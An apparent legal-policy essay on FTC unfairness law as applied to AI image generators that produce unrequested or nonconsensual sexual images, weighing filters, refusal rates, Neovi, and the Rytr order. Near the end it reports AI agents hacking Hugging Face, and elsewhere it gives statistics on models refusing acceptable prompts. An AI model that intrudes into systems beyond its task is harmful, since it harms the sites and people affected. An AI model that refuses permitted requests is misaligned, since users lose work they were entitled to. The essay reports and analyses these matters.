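Switching to another product is easier than it was for Orkin's customers, because many image generators are free and take a minute to try. But a user who wants a safer one has to know which is safer. A buyer can learn little about ordinary use from OpenAI's 0.7% figure for DALL·E 3, and could not compare it with a rival's figure from different prompts. When the FTC objected in 1980 to sellers who withhold performance data, it included those who "fail to generate" the data, and cited its rules on labels for home insulation and on octane numbers at gasoline pumps. A company that has never measured how often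 harmless prompts produce unsafe images has a weak basis for blaming users who failed to compare products.

Users' options afterwards vary more. Unlike many of Amazon's customers, they know at once that something has gone wrong. Closing the window is usually enough for a surprised adult, but a teacher who has just shown the image to a class can't take it back. If she knew about the risk, it would be reasonable to expect her to have generated the picture before the lesson.

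### What people learn from repeated use

Most users would have no reason from experience to expect the harm. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 returns a sexual image, someone who makes ten images a week will use the product for nearly two years, on average, before seeing one. They then have reason to expect another, but the chance on the next prompt is still one in 1,000, and they can prevent it only by giving up the product. One bad image therefore weakens a user's claim only slightly.

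The claim is much weaker if the failures follow a pattern. A user who has seen "car accident" return women in underwear three times, and then types it again during a meeting, could easily have avoided the result. A California appeals court took a similar view of Gary Davis, a borrower who complained about repeated late fees. His claim failed because he could reasonably have avoided the injury, according to FindLaw's summary of the decision, *Davis v. Ford Motor Credit Co* (2009). Someone who has seen dozens of sexual images and keeps using the generator because they enjoy it has also made a choice, much as Davis did when he kept paying his fee.

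Such users don't defeat the FTC's case for everyone else, because new people keep signing up. A company might instead argue that the public now knows what these products do. *FTC v. Amazon* gives that argument some support. According to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*, the judge found that consumers were generally unaware of in-app charges until June 2014, which implies that a later customer might have had a harder case. But people learned from the best-known episode, the flood of Grok images on X, that a model may produce sexual images when users ask for them. Someone who followed that story could still be surprised to get a sexual image after asking for a picture of a picnic.

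### Users who turned on an adult mode

A user who turns on an adult mode has a much weaker claim, because they had reason to expect sexual images and could have turned the mode off. The strength of the claim depends on what they understood the setting to do. A user would find it much harder to claim surprise if a preset were labeled "may remove clothing" than if it were labeled "spicy," as Grok Imagine's was.

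A user may also forget that the setting is on. Suppose someone turns on adult mode to make a novel's cover and three months later asks for a birthday card for a niece. If the app clearly shows that the mode is still on, the user could have avoided getting adult content. If the only sign is a switch four menus down, the company has a problem like Amazon's, since people can't rely on a control when they don't know whether it is on. Agreeing to sexual images of adults also doesn't mean agreeing to a sexual image of someone who looks like a child.

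### People who never used the product

If a person depicted in an output counts as a consumer, the easiest condition for the FTC to prove is that she could not reasonably have avoided the harm. A woman whose classmate alters her photo with an AI model has seen no warning, has accepted no terms and has no settings to change.

A company could still suggest steps she might have taken. She could have kept her photos off the internet, but that is a lot to ask, and it would not stop friends, employers or a school from posting pictures of her. She could sue the person who made the image, but the commissioners gave private lawsuits as an example of a remedy that may be too expensive to expect people to use. She could ask the company to take the image down. Like Orkin's program for customers who complained, this helps only people who know they have been harmed, and her whole school may have seen the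 picture by the time she finds out.

A list of people who refuse to appear in generated images would be somewhat better, though she would have to find and join a separate list for every generator. The company could give her a real choice by asking her permission before it edits her photo, much as Coughenour thought Amazon should have asked parents before it charged them. That would be difficult because the app would need a way to identify and reach her.

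### Children who lie and parents who don't know

A child who enters a false year of birth could have told the truth, and a company would argue that it can't protect people who lie to it. This argument is fair when a 17-year-old lies to get sexual images, but much less persuasive when an 11-year-old claims to be 13 to open an account with a general chatbot, since her lie had nothing to do with sex.

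Whether a precaution is reasonable also depends on who has to take it. The FTC banned advertisements for fake cancer cures instead of requiring fuller disclosure, partly because cancer patients were so susceptible to them. Children have at least as good a claim to that protection. A company that asks users only for their year of birth should expect some false answers. If a user later mentions her seventh-grade homework, the company has evidence of her real age, whatever year she entered when she signed up.

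Parents can do more than children, but only if they know that the child uses the product, that it can produce sexual content and that a control exists. Amazon had offered parental controls too, but it still lost its case. Coughenour wrote that many of its arguments "improperly assume a familiarity" with in-app purchases. Sometimes parents have no controls to use. eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure* reported that OpenAI was still preparing parental controls for its AI tool when the FTC began to study companion chatbots in September 2025.

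The case is harder when a parent ignored a prominent notice and the simple control that came with it. The decision in Davis's case suggests that this parent could have avoided the harm, but it was the child who was harmed. In *Amazon* the same people paid the bills and had the controls, so Coughenour did not have to decide whether a parent's carelessness counts against a child. The FTC's old settlement with Philip Morris is some evidence that it does not, because parents could presumably have picked up the free razor blades before their small children did. But a settlement is weak support, and a company could reasonably argue that Congress meant families to look after themselves where they can.

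### The FTC's questions to chatbot companies

The FTC's study could supply some of the missing facts. The agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Meador supported the study after news reports that chatbots from several companies had held sexual conversations with underage users, and that in some cases the companies had known of the risk but not disclosed it. He contrasted chatbots with older internet platforms, which present "known risks" and give parents some control over them.

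The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer. Its definition of a companion is broad enough to cover a general chatbot that offers advice or entertainment. Many of the questions bear directly on whether users and parents could have avoided harm:

- **Age limits:** which age checks the company uses, which others it considered and why it rejected them, and what it does when a user's messages suggest that they are a minor.
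- **Sexual content:** how the company decided how much sexual conversation to allow, including with minors, and how common it is in each age group.
- **Testing:** what harms the company looked for before and after release, what standard a product had to meet, and who approved it.
- **Disclosure:** what the company told users about risks and limitations, and what it told app stores when they set age ratings.
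- **Settings:** whether each parental control was on by default, and how many people opted in.

The last question may be the most useful. If a company's own records showed that only a few parents had turned on a control, it would struggle to argue that the control gave families a realistic way to avoid harm. The company might reply that the other parents knew about the control and didn't want it, but the FTC could check that against the complaints, which it also ordered the companies to produce. Records of age checks the company rejected could also help show that it knew its existing check was easy to fool.

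The FTC had apparently published no findings from its chatbot study by early December 2026. Since the study began, the agency has opened a separate, broader investigation of AI safety (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Even if the chatbot study produces a report, parents may not be able to use it to choose a product, because the FTC promised to publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

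## Weighing the benefits of the model against the harm

A practice that injures people who could not avoid it can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the injury. Image generators have many benefits, most of them small, and a company defending such a product would want to count them all. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools.

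In the Unfairness Statement, the FTC said it would not call a practice unfair "unless it is injurious in its net effects." Its example was a seller who leaves out complicated technical data, which makes it harder for buyers to choose but may also lower the price they pay. The FTC said it would also consider the costs of a remedy, including burdens on society such as extra paperwork and "reduced incentives to innovation and capital formation."

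A remedy can also do good beyond the injuries it directly prevents. The commissioners cited their 1975 Holder Rule, which lets people who buy on credit assert against the lender the claims they have against the seller. They had expected the rule to lead lenders to police sellers, and judged this benefit worth more than the rule would cost. Similarly, if the FTC held a company responsible for the failures of an image model licensed from a developer, the company would have a reason to demand better test results from that developer.

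### The whole model or the missing filter

The result depends heavily on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is offering the model at all, the benefits include everything people do with it, and a low rate of unrequested explicit output will almost never outweigh them. If it is releasing the model without an output filter, the only benefits that count are those a filter would remove, which are the money the company saves and the harmless pictures the filter would block by mistake.

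Section 5 does not explain how to define a practice. The FTC writes the complaint, so it defines the practice first, usually as something the company failed to do. For example, it accused International Harvester of selling tractors without an adequate warning, rather than of selling tractors at all. A company could object that this makes the test too easy to meet, because after any accident an agency can find some inexpensive precaution that nobody took.

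That objection has some force, but defining the practice narrowly also limits the remedy the FTC can win. If the unfair practice is the missing filter, the natural remedy is an order to install one. To get the model taken off the market, the FTC would have to justify the loss of the whole model, because the Unfairness Statement counts the costs of the remedy.

The FTC would also have to name a safeguard that works. Refusing sexual prompts doesn't protect a user who asks for a picture of a picnic and gets an explicit image, so a complaint about unrequested explicit output should focus on checking images after the model generates them.

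### What filters catch and what they wrongly block

Companies publish more about the unsafe images their filters catch than about the harmless ones they block. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds. Of the 685 forbidden images produced, the check on finished images caught 87.3%, the check on prompts caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. The 87.3% figure is the relevant one for an innocent prompt. In the model's slower "thinking" mode, the image check caught only 76.9%, though this mode produced far fewer forbidden images.

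OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the next version, released in September 2026. On prompts designed to produce sexual images, the more precise of its two models showed the user a forbidden image 0.52% of the time, compared with 2.07% for the old version. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 193 prompts, in which the new model would have shown one forbidden image and the old version four. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. Neither document reports how many harmless images the filters blocked, so the FTC would have data on the harm but not on the benefits lost to filtering, and it needs both to weigh one against the other.

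According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the video generator's filters caught 96.0% of sexual videos that did not use a real person's likeness and wrongly blocked 3.8% of acceptable videos. For sexual videos that did use a real person's likeness, the filters caught 98.4% and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable videos. The tests used prompts from people who were trying to get forbidden content, so the acceptable videos were probably closer to being forbidden than most.

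A safeguard's measured benefits and drawbacks can depend heavily on the test prompts. In March 2025, OpenAI measured the effect of adding refusals by the chat model to its existing checks on prompts and images. On prompts from outside testers trying to break the system, the safety score rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the score for not refusing acceptable requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the same change raised the safety score by 0.3 percentage points and lowered the other score by 0.3 points, to 99.3%. A lawyer could use the first result to argue that the safeguard blocks too many acceptable requests for the safety it adds, and the second to argue that it blocks very few more than the existing checks did. The second result is better evidence of what most users would lose, because its prompts were meant to resemble ordinary use.

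Models refuse some harmless requests much more often than others. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) tested five image generators on acceptable prompts that sounded risky, and on harmful versions of the same prompts. In the sexual category, Google's Imagen 3 refused every harmful prompt but also 68% of the acceptable ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused only 7.5% of the acceptable prompts, but it returned harmful content for another 6% of them. The researchers selected prompts that a different model tended to refuse, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

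Across all categories, the systems that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more acceptable ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the trade-off varies between systems. The version of DALL·E 3 for outside developers refused 98.5% of the harmful sexual prompts, almost as many as Imagen 3 did, but only half as many acceptable ones as Imagen 3. The FTC could use a comparison like this against a company that claimed it could not make its product safer without ruining it.

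*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) found an even wider gap between methods. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts, a simple text classifier caught between 11% and 46% of the unsafe prompts in six collections of prompts for nudity. The researchers' own method, which reads the image model's internal activity during the first 15 of 50 steps, caught between 78% and 100%. It also saves computing power by stopping a bad image early. The researchers tested it on unsafe prompts, however, so nobody yet knows how well it would catch a sexual image produced by a harmless prompt. A 5% error rate would also be too high for a popular product, since it would block 50,000 of every million harmless requests.

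### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a company's generator has no output filter and receives a million harmless requests a day, and the company could add a filter.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless requests per day | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a request returns an explicit image (p) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of explicit images the filter would stop (s) | 90% |
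| Share of harmless images it would wrongly block (f) | 0.5% |
| Value of a harmless image to the user (b) | $0.10 |
| Cost of checking one image (c) | $0.001 |
| Average injury per explicit image (h) | Unknown |

Without the filter, the product returns 1,000 explicit images a day. The filter would stop 900 of them. It would also block 4,995 harmless images, which would cost users about $500, and the company would pay $1,000 to run it. Leaving out the filter therefore saves about $1,500 a day in total, and lets through 900 more explicit images. It does more harm than good if

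p × s × h > (1 − p) × f × b + c

With these values, that happens when the average injury per explicit image is more than about $1.67.

The answer is very different if the practice being judged is offering the model at all. The 999,000 harmless images are worth $99,900 a day, so the average injury would have to be about $100 before the harm outweighed the benefit. If the average injury is $5, the model does $5,000 of harm a day, a small fraction of its benefits, and offering it is lawful. But a $1,500 filter would prevent $4,500 of that harm, so leaving out the filter fails this part of the test. The two ways of defining the practice give opposite results for any average injury between $1.67 and $100.

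Changing one value at a time moves the point at which leaving out the filter becomes harmful overall:

| Change | Average injury needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | $1.67 |
| Filter stops only 77% of explicit images | $1.95 |
| Filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless images | $6.66 |
| Checking an image costs one cent | $11.67 |
| 1 request in 100 returns an explicit image | $0.17 |
| 1 request in 10,000 returns an explicit image | $16.67 |

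The outcome depends most on the average injury, which is much harder to measure than the rate of explicit images. The company can measure that rate by running harmless prompts and counting the explicit images the model produces. The accuracy of the filter matters less than either.

Only injuries that meet the first two conditions count, so the annoyance of a surprised adult probably adds nothing. The average harm per image then depends on how often an explicit image does serious damage, for example by getting a teacher fired. If a serious injury is valued at $50,000 and one image in 1,000 causes one, the average is $50 and the company should clearly have installed the filter. If only one image in a million does, the average is five cents and the company was right to leave it out. The break-even rate is about one in 30,000. Economists who agree on everything about the filter could still disagree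 about the case, because they wouldn't know whether the product's actual rate was above or below that.

Where sexual images are common, the missing figure for average injury matters much less. In the sample of images that Grok posted on X, about 65% were sexualized. At that rate, with the other values unchanged, the filter would be worthwhile if the average injury were more than a fifth of a cent. Some of the people in those pictures may have agreed to them, but the result would be the same even if most had.

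Company size also matters, because a company has to pay to set up a filter as well as to run it. If setting up and maintaining one cost $200,000 a year, the average injury needed would rise to about $2.30 for the product with a million requests a day and to about $63 for one with 10,000. Since the statute counts benefits to competition, a small company could argue that an expensive safeguard would leave the market to its largest rivals. It could avoid much of the expense by renting a ready-made filter, though some that researchers have tested work badly.

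### How much proof the FTC needs

Congress has not required the FTC to fill in a table like this. Herrine cites a 1993 Senate report on the bill that created the test, in which the committee wrote that the agency need not quantify every cost and benefit "in every case" because doing so would often be unnecessary or impossible. James Miller, who brought a more market-minded approach to the FTC in the 1980s, acknowledged at his confirmation hearing that anyone applying cost-benefit analysis would do so subjectively.

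The courts have not required much more. Herrine knows of only one attempt to hold an agency to something like the stricter, choice-based reading. It was a dissent in a 1985 consumer credit case, and later courts largely ignored it. *International Harvester* and *Wyndham* were also fairly easy to weigh, since mailing a warning would have cost little compared with the harm of severe burns, and Wyndham never argued the issue. An image filter could be harder to weigh if it also blocks harmless pictures.

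The FTC's current leaders want more evidence than the courts do. Christopher Mufarrige, the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* that the agency should use Section 5 only where a company undermines consumer choice or where "empirical evidence enables us to satisfy the balancing test" (Mufarrige, 2025). He accused the previous leadership of cutting the analysis short in privacy cases by asserting that consumers had a right and treating that as settling the matter.

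Mufarrige also wants the FTC to compare any action with what would happen without it. This could weaken a case against a company that was already fixing its product. For instance, X restricted Grok's photo editing within about two weeks, so the FTC could credit an order issued a year later only with preventing harm that those restrictions had missed.

He spoke for himself rather than for the commissioners. In a footnote, he wrote that his bureau was looking mainly for evidence of concrete financial injury, but was open to a broader idea of harm where the evidence concerned matters such as children's privacy or intimate imagery. The agency's economists might therefore accept less precise figures on the harm from a fake nude of a real person than from a picture that merely surprised somebody.

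### Three views of the balance

Some people would start with a presumption in favor of a new general-purpose technology. Mufarrige objects to detailed rules written in advance, which he thinks treat new technology as "guilty until proven innocent," and criticizes the FTC's earlier case against the AI writing tool Rytr. To show how much consumers gain from sharing information online, he cites an estimate that ten digital services give Americans $1.29 trillion in benefits a year, an amount that makes almost any injury look small by comparison.

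This presumption is reasonable because regulators can identify the people a new technology has injured but can only guess at its future uses, so they are likely to undercount its benefits. The argument is strong against banning an image model but much weaker against requiring an output filter, because OpenAI has run such filters for years while continuing to release improved models.

Others think that when a company leaves out a cheap safeguard, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm. *International Harvester* and the data security cases support this view, since customers did not benefit from a missing warning or a default password.

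But image filters also make models less useful by refusing acceptable prompts. In March 2025 OpenAI's head of model behavior wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" toward preventing real-world harm. OpenAI has commercial reasons to refuse less, but the results from Cheng and colleagues show that the problem is real. Cheng and colleagues also had a language model reword the acceptable prompts. In the sexual category, this cut refusals by the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 from 36.5% to 7%, but only about two-thirds of the new prompts kept their original meaning, so users would also have received more pictures that didn't match their requests.

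A filter that compares the image with the request would block fewer images that users want. It could allow a nude that an adult asked for and block the same nude if the request was for a picture of a picnic. The argument that there is nothing to weigh against the harm is closest to true for this kind of filter.

Herrine disagrees with the usual calculation. In his view, the FTC spent four decades treating markets as nearly perfect, as though they needed only better information to give people what they wanted. That made it natural to value everything by what people would pay. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have, and buyers often have little power over sellers. The worked example shares this flaw because it values a harmless picture at ten cents on the grounds that a user might pay that much. Valuing injuries the same way would mean counting the humiliation of a teenager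 with no money as close to nothing. If she has never used the product, she also has no purchase that could show her preferences.

Herrine would not abandon balancing. When a practice violates a clearly established policy, such as the ban on deception, he thinks lawmakers have already done the weighing and the FTC need not repeat it. In other cases, he would have the agency use existing law to explain why one interest should come before another. Protecting one person from a risk of death, for example, should normally come before another person's convenience. He also thinks the FTC should often wait for guidance from Congress when an issue is really new, as some harms from generative models might well be.

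Herrine's approach takes better account of people outside the market, but it is harder to reconcile with the statute's limit on public policy. He reads that limit as stopping the FTC only from using policy in place of the unfairness test. He knows of no decision that has struck down an unfairness action for misusing public policy, but a skeptical court could issue the first. The Unfairness Statement is a safer basis because it lets the FTC consult public policy when deciding how much weight to give each cost and benefit. The agency could cite the laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery as a reason to give no weight to the enjoyment of a user who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

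### When women and children bear the harm

The statute compares total injury with total benefits and does not mention who suffers the injury or who gets the benefits. Suppose a feature seriously injures ten women, at $50,000 each, and gives ten million users a benefit worth six cents each. The benefits, at $600,000, outweigh the injuries, at $500,000, even if none of the women ever used the product.

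Defining the practice narrowly avoids this result in most cases. If a filter would protect the women and cost users a tenth of a cent each, the FTC would compare $500,000 of harm with $10,000 of cost. But if the only safeguard that worked were to withdraw the feature, the FTC would again have to weigh the women's injuries against the feature's full benefit to users. Herrine would let regulators value money differently depending on who gets it. The statute does not require this, and it does not specify whether they may do it or how much more a dollar of harm to an injured woman should count than a dollar of benefit to a user.

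The FTC could protect children more easily by considering them separately from adults. Mufarrige said that significant, unavoidable harm to children that no benefits outweigh is "a Section 5 problem," which restates the ordinary test. But the FTC could define the practice as giving *minors* a product without a strict filter. Most of the benefits to adults would then no longer count in the comparison, though the FTC would still have to weigh the trouble of checking ages and the pictures lost by adults whom the company mistook for children.

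Companies already give up some of a model's usefulness to reduce harm. In 2025 OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photos of children, and it built a classifier to detect them, tuned to label doubtful cases as children. In a test, the classifier recognized 97% of the realistic children, but about one in five of the images it labeled as realistic children showed something else. Some adults would therefore have been unable to edit their own pictures. OpenAI evidently thought missing fewer children was worth these errors, and the FTC could cite such a decision against a rival that claimed they were too great a loss for users.

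The agency could not set up a separate, stricter product for women in the same way, because the women who need protection often appear in the images without using the product themselves. A filter may also burden women, since detectors flag images of women more often than images of men, though sometimes correctly. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless images overall could block 0.9% of those that show women and 0.1% of those that show men. A woman who sells swimwear or teaches breastfeeding would lose far more than the average user.

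## When the company answers for what users ask for

A company's practice is unfair only if it causes the injury. If a model returns a sexual image in response to a request about a picnic, the company has nobody else to blame. But if a user uploads a classmate's photo and asks for a nude, the company will argue that the user caused the harm and that it only supplied a tool.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a similar argument in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (McKeown, 2010). From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran Qchex, a website that made checks. A user registered with a name and an email address, then entered details for a bank account, a payee, and an amount. The software turned these into a check that met US banking rules and needed no signature. Neovi emailed the check to the payee to print, or a related company, G7, printed and mailed it.

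Bank account details are easy to obtain, so con artists used the site to write checks on other people's accounts. Over six years, Neovi froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all the checks drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC. One woman received a $4,000 check as a gift from a man she had met online. At his suggestion, she wired $3,000 to his friend in Nigeria, and she lost that money because the check was fraudulent.

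As a precaution, Neovi began in 2005 to deposit a few cents in a user's bank account and ask the user to report the exact amount. But it did not apply this test to existing users or to emailed checks, and someone who passed it for one bank account could still draw on others. X's January 2026 restrictions on Grok left a similar gap because the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos.

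### Who made the check

Neovi argued that only its users created checks, because the software produced nothing until a user typed something in. McKeown, who wrote the opinion, replied that by that reasoning a publisher could deny creating books because authors supply the words. Users also could not have made the checks without the software, so Neovi's argument would mean that nobody had made them. She held that both Neovi and its users had contributed, and that "a single violation of the Act may have more than one perpetrator."

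She also stressed that Neovi was liable for harm it had done "through its own deeds", by creating and delivering checks without verifying them, and not for aiding and abetting. This reasoning fits an image generator well, because the user supplies a photo and a sentence but the company's computers make and deliver the picture. Grok also posted its pictures publicly.

The FTC had to prove only that the injury was a "predictable consequence" of what Neovi did, not that the company actually knew of the harm. The FTC could easily show this because Neovi had received hundreds of letters and thousands of phone calls about unauthorized checks, and its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning. Six weeks later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld a $1,779,700 restitution order against a payment processor that had debited consumers'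 accounts while "knowing or consciously avoiding knowing" that they had not authorized the debits.

Neovi also said that thieves already had the victims' account details, so the victims would have had to protect their accounts anyway. McKeown answered that a company can't escape liability by arguing that somebody else would have done the harm. The owner of an app that undresses people could expect the same answer if it argued that its users would otherwise go to a rival.

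*Neovi* also helps answer whether a depicted person is a consumer. Account holders could lose money without ever visiting Qchex, and the judges treated them as injured consumers. Nobody seems to have disputed the point, so the decision doesn't settle it, but the FTC won this case against a defendant that fought it, whereas its judgment against MyEx was by default.

*FTC Busts Check-Issuing Website for Unfair Practices* (2010), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticized this view of causation because it could apply to services all over the internet. For example, there would be no PayPal fraud without PayPal. The post also noted that the judges had ignored the federal immunity for user-supplied content, but said the immunity probably would not have protected Neovi.

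The PayPal objection is fair on causation. McKeown did not specify how much misuse makes an injury predictable, and the operator of any popular service can predict some misuse. Most of the limits on liability therefore have to come from the rest of the unfairness test. Neovi could show little benefit, because an expert testified that large banks provided the same service more cheaply and safely. A company offering an image generator would have far more benefits to show.

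However, the practice in *Neovi* was creating *unverified* checks. The injunction let the company keep creating checks if it verified the accounts first. A similar order covering Grok could allow photo editing but forbid edits that undress people without their consent.

### The review writer

Fourteen years later, the FTC tried to hold an AI company responsible for text that its users requested, then changed its mind. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that drafted emails, song lyrics, advertisements and much else. According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company added a feature in April 2021 for writing customer reviews. A user entered a product name or some keywords and picked a tone, and the software returned up to three drafts. Subscribers could generate unlimited drafts for $29 a month.

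In September 2024, the FTC charged Rytr, whose AI service drafted reviews, with giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, a theory that makes a supplier liable for the tools it provides to others. The agency also charged that offering the service was unfair in itself. It alleged that the drafts contained specific details the user had not supplied, so they would almost certainly be false if someone posted them. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, under an order that was to last 20 years.

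Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented. Holyoak dealt mainly with unfairness. She wrote that the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted, and had assumed that users copied the drafts without correcting them. She also wrote that the FTC had ignored what honest customers might gain. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the owner that the dog had been shedding more. The owner could then correct the draft and warn other buyers. She thought the ban would have been too broad even if Rytr had broken the law.

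Holyoak also complained that the FTC did not specify how long users had taken to generate their drafts. This objection is strong for the 630 subscribers with more than 100 drafts each, but weak for the heaviest users. The review feature was about three and a half years old, and 10,000 drafts over that whole period would still be about eight a day, or nearly three requests a day if each returned three drafts. Few honest shoppers have that much to review. The FTC had good reason to suspect fake reviews, but it had not shown that any reached a consumer.

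Ferguson disputed the means and instrumentalities charge. The theory dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody because the retailers who bought the clothing knew the truth. The Court held that it had given the retailers the means to defraud their customers. Ferguson accepted that holding but argued that Rytr had made no false statement and that its tool had honest uses. He wrote that under the majority's theory, anyone who sold pencils, printers or billboards would be equally liable.

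For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, he thought the FTC should have to prove that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that its customer would break the law. His colleagues had apparently accepted that standard earlier that year. After complaints that a proposed rule against impersonating businesses would punish innocent suppliers, they withdrew the provision on suppliers and proposed one covering only those who "knew or had reason to know" of the misuse.

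### Why the FTC dropped the Rytr order

Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and in a plan that July the White House told the FTC to review past orders that held back AI. In December he and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, canceled the Rytr order with Rytr's consent. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they recognized at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable under the means and instrumentalities theory, and found that the complaint against Rytr fit none of them.

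| What the supplier does | Why this did not cover Rytr | Image product it might cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers | Rytr wrote no such material itself, and the FTC had not alleged that anyone used a false review | Few, since a fake nude is rarely marketing material |
| Supplies a product that is inherently deceptive | The software could draft honest reviews | Perhaps an app with no real use except making convincing fake nudes |
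| Supplies a customer it knows, or has reason to know, will violate Section 5 | The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers used the reviews to deceive | A generator whose owner keeps serving a commercial site after learning that the site sells fake nudes of real people |

The commissioners wrote that the separate unfairness charge failed at the start because the FTC had not alleged facts showing that Rytr injured anyone or was likely to. The agency had also claimed that the review feature had almost no legitimate use, while describing in the same complaint how it produced a quick draft that users could edit. The commissioners added that consumers benefit from new tools, even though almost all tools also have illegal uses.

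This reasoning is persuasive on injury but less so on what Rytr had reason to know, since a company whose customers generate tens of thousands of reviews might at least be expected to ask why. Nobody argued this point, because Rytr was happy to be free of the order, and no court reviewed the decision. The FTC replaced one untested interpretation with another, and future commissioners could change it again.

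Ferguson and Meador did not mention *Neovi*, which federal trial courts in the western states must still follow. The two cases can be reconciled because the FTC proved fraud on a huge scale in *Neovi*, whereas the charge against Rytr failed because the injury requirement wasn't met, so the question of who caused the injury never had to be decided. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees the same distinction in the FTC's current policy, which it says focuses on actual harm to consumers rather than theoretical risks.

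The FTC still pursues companies that help others do harm. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) defended the Rytr reversal but also said that the agency was pursuing firms that help dishonest merchants take payments from consumers. One of his examples was Paddle, a payment company that agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it had facilitated deceptive tech-support schemes.

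### Testing the reasoning on explicit images

The Rytr decision gives the most protection to a general image tool that a few users abuse. The company can point to the tool's other uses, and the FTC needs evidence of real injury. After so many Grok images appeared on X, the agency could easily find pictures that had reached the public. It would still have to prove how those pictures harmed the women in them, and define the practice narrowly enough that ordinary photo editing did not count in the company's favor.

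The decision is much less useful to a company whose model adds the sexual content itself. Rytr's software also added things users hadn't typed, but Holyoak answered that a user could correct a draft before posting it. A child who asks for a picture of a car accident and gets a sexual one can't correct it before seeing it. There is also no wrongdoer between the company and the child, so the FTC doesn't need the means and instrumentalities theory. It can bring an ordinary unfairness case if it can show substantial injury.

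The comparison with drafts is closer when the model depicts someone nude without being asked. When The Verge's reporter got a video of a topless Taylor Swift, she could have deleted it, and much of the harm to Swift would have depended on whether the reporter shared it. But even when a user shares such a video, the company supplied the nudity, and *Neovi* would make it hard for the company to claim that only the user caused the harm.

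Ferguson's dissent provides much of the argument against a company that markets its product for making nudes of real people and knows that users abuse it. He cited *Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that companies that had distributed file-sharing software to promote illegal copying could be liable for their users' copying. He also cited a 1963 case against the Waltham Watch Company, which had licensed its name to a clock seller. Waltham knew the seller was misleading buyers into thinking Waltham had made the clocks, and did nothing to stop this.

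Suppose an app's owner advertises that the app can undress anyone and ignores complaints from women who appear in its pictures. The owner resembles both Grokster and Waltham, but might still argue that some adults use the app on photos of themselves. In the Rytr order, the commissioners wrote that it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive when it has a legitimate use that helps consumers. Older cases were harder on suppliers. Courts upheld FTC orders against the makers of punchboards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries, and in one case the boards were "designed and used primarily" for that purpose. If a court applied that test to the app, a few consensual pictures would not be a defense.

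Using means and instrumentalities against such an app also faces a more technical obstacle. The theory requires the supplier to be helping someone else violate Section 5, which covers only practices "in or affecting commerce." A boy who makes a nude of a classmate to humiliate her isn't running a business, so he has probably not violated Section 5, even if he has broken other laws.

The theory works better when the customers are businesses. In 2012 the FTC settled with DesignerWare, whose software let rent-to-own stores secretly photograph people through the webcams of rented computers. The FTC had charged the company with, among other things, giving the stores the means to commit unfair acts. *Neovi* is the better precedent for an app that individuals use against one another, because McKeown looked at the company's own conduct and did not require the con artists to have violated Section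 5 themselves.

### Ferguson on agents and tools

In April 2026, FTC Chairman Ferguson told a Senate committee that the agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). That summer, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The public argument then turned to whether a company must answer for its agent when the agent does something the company never intended.

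Ferguson gave his view on September 25 at a Reuters event in Austin. Hennis (2026) reports in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson objected to descriptions of agents that "break loose" with wills of their own. He said some companies had described their systems as acting beyond human control, but audit trails later showed the systems doing what someone had told them to do. When a tool follows an instruction, he said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also thought it was too early for new laws.

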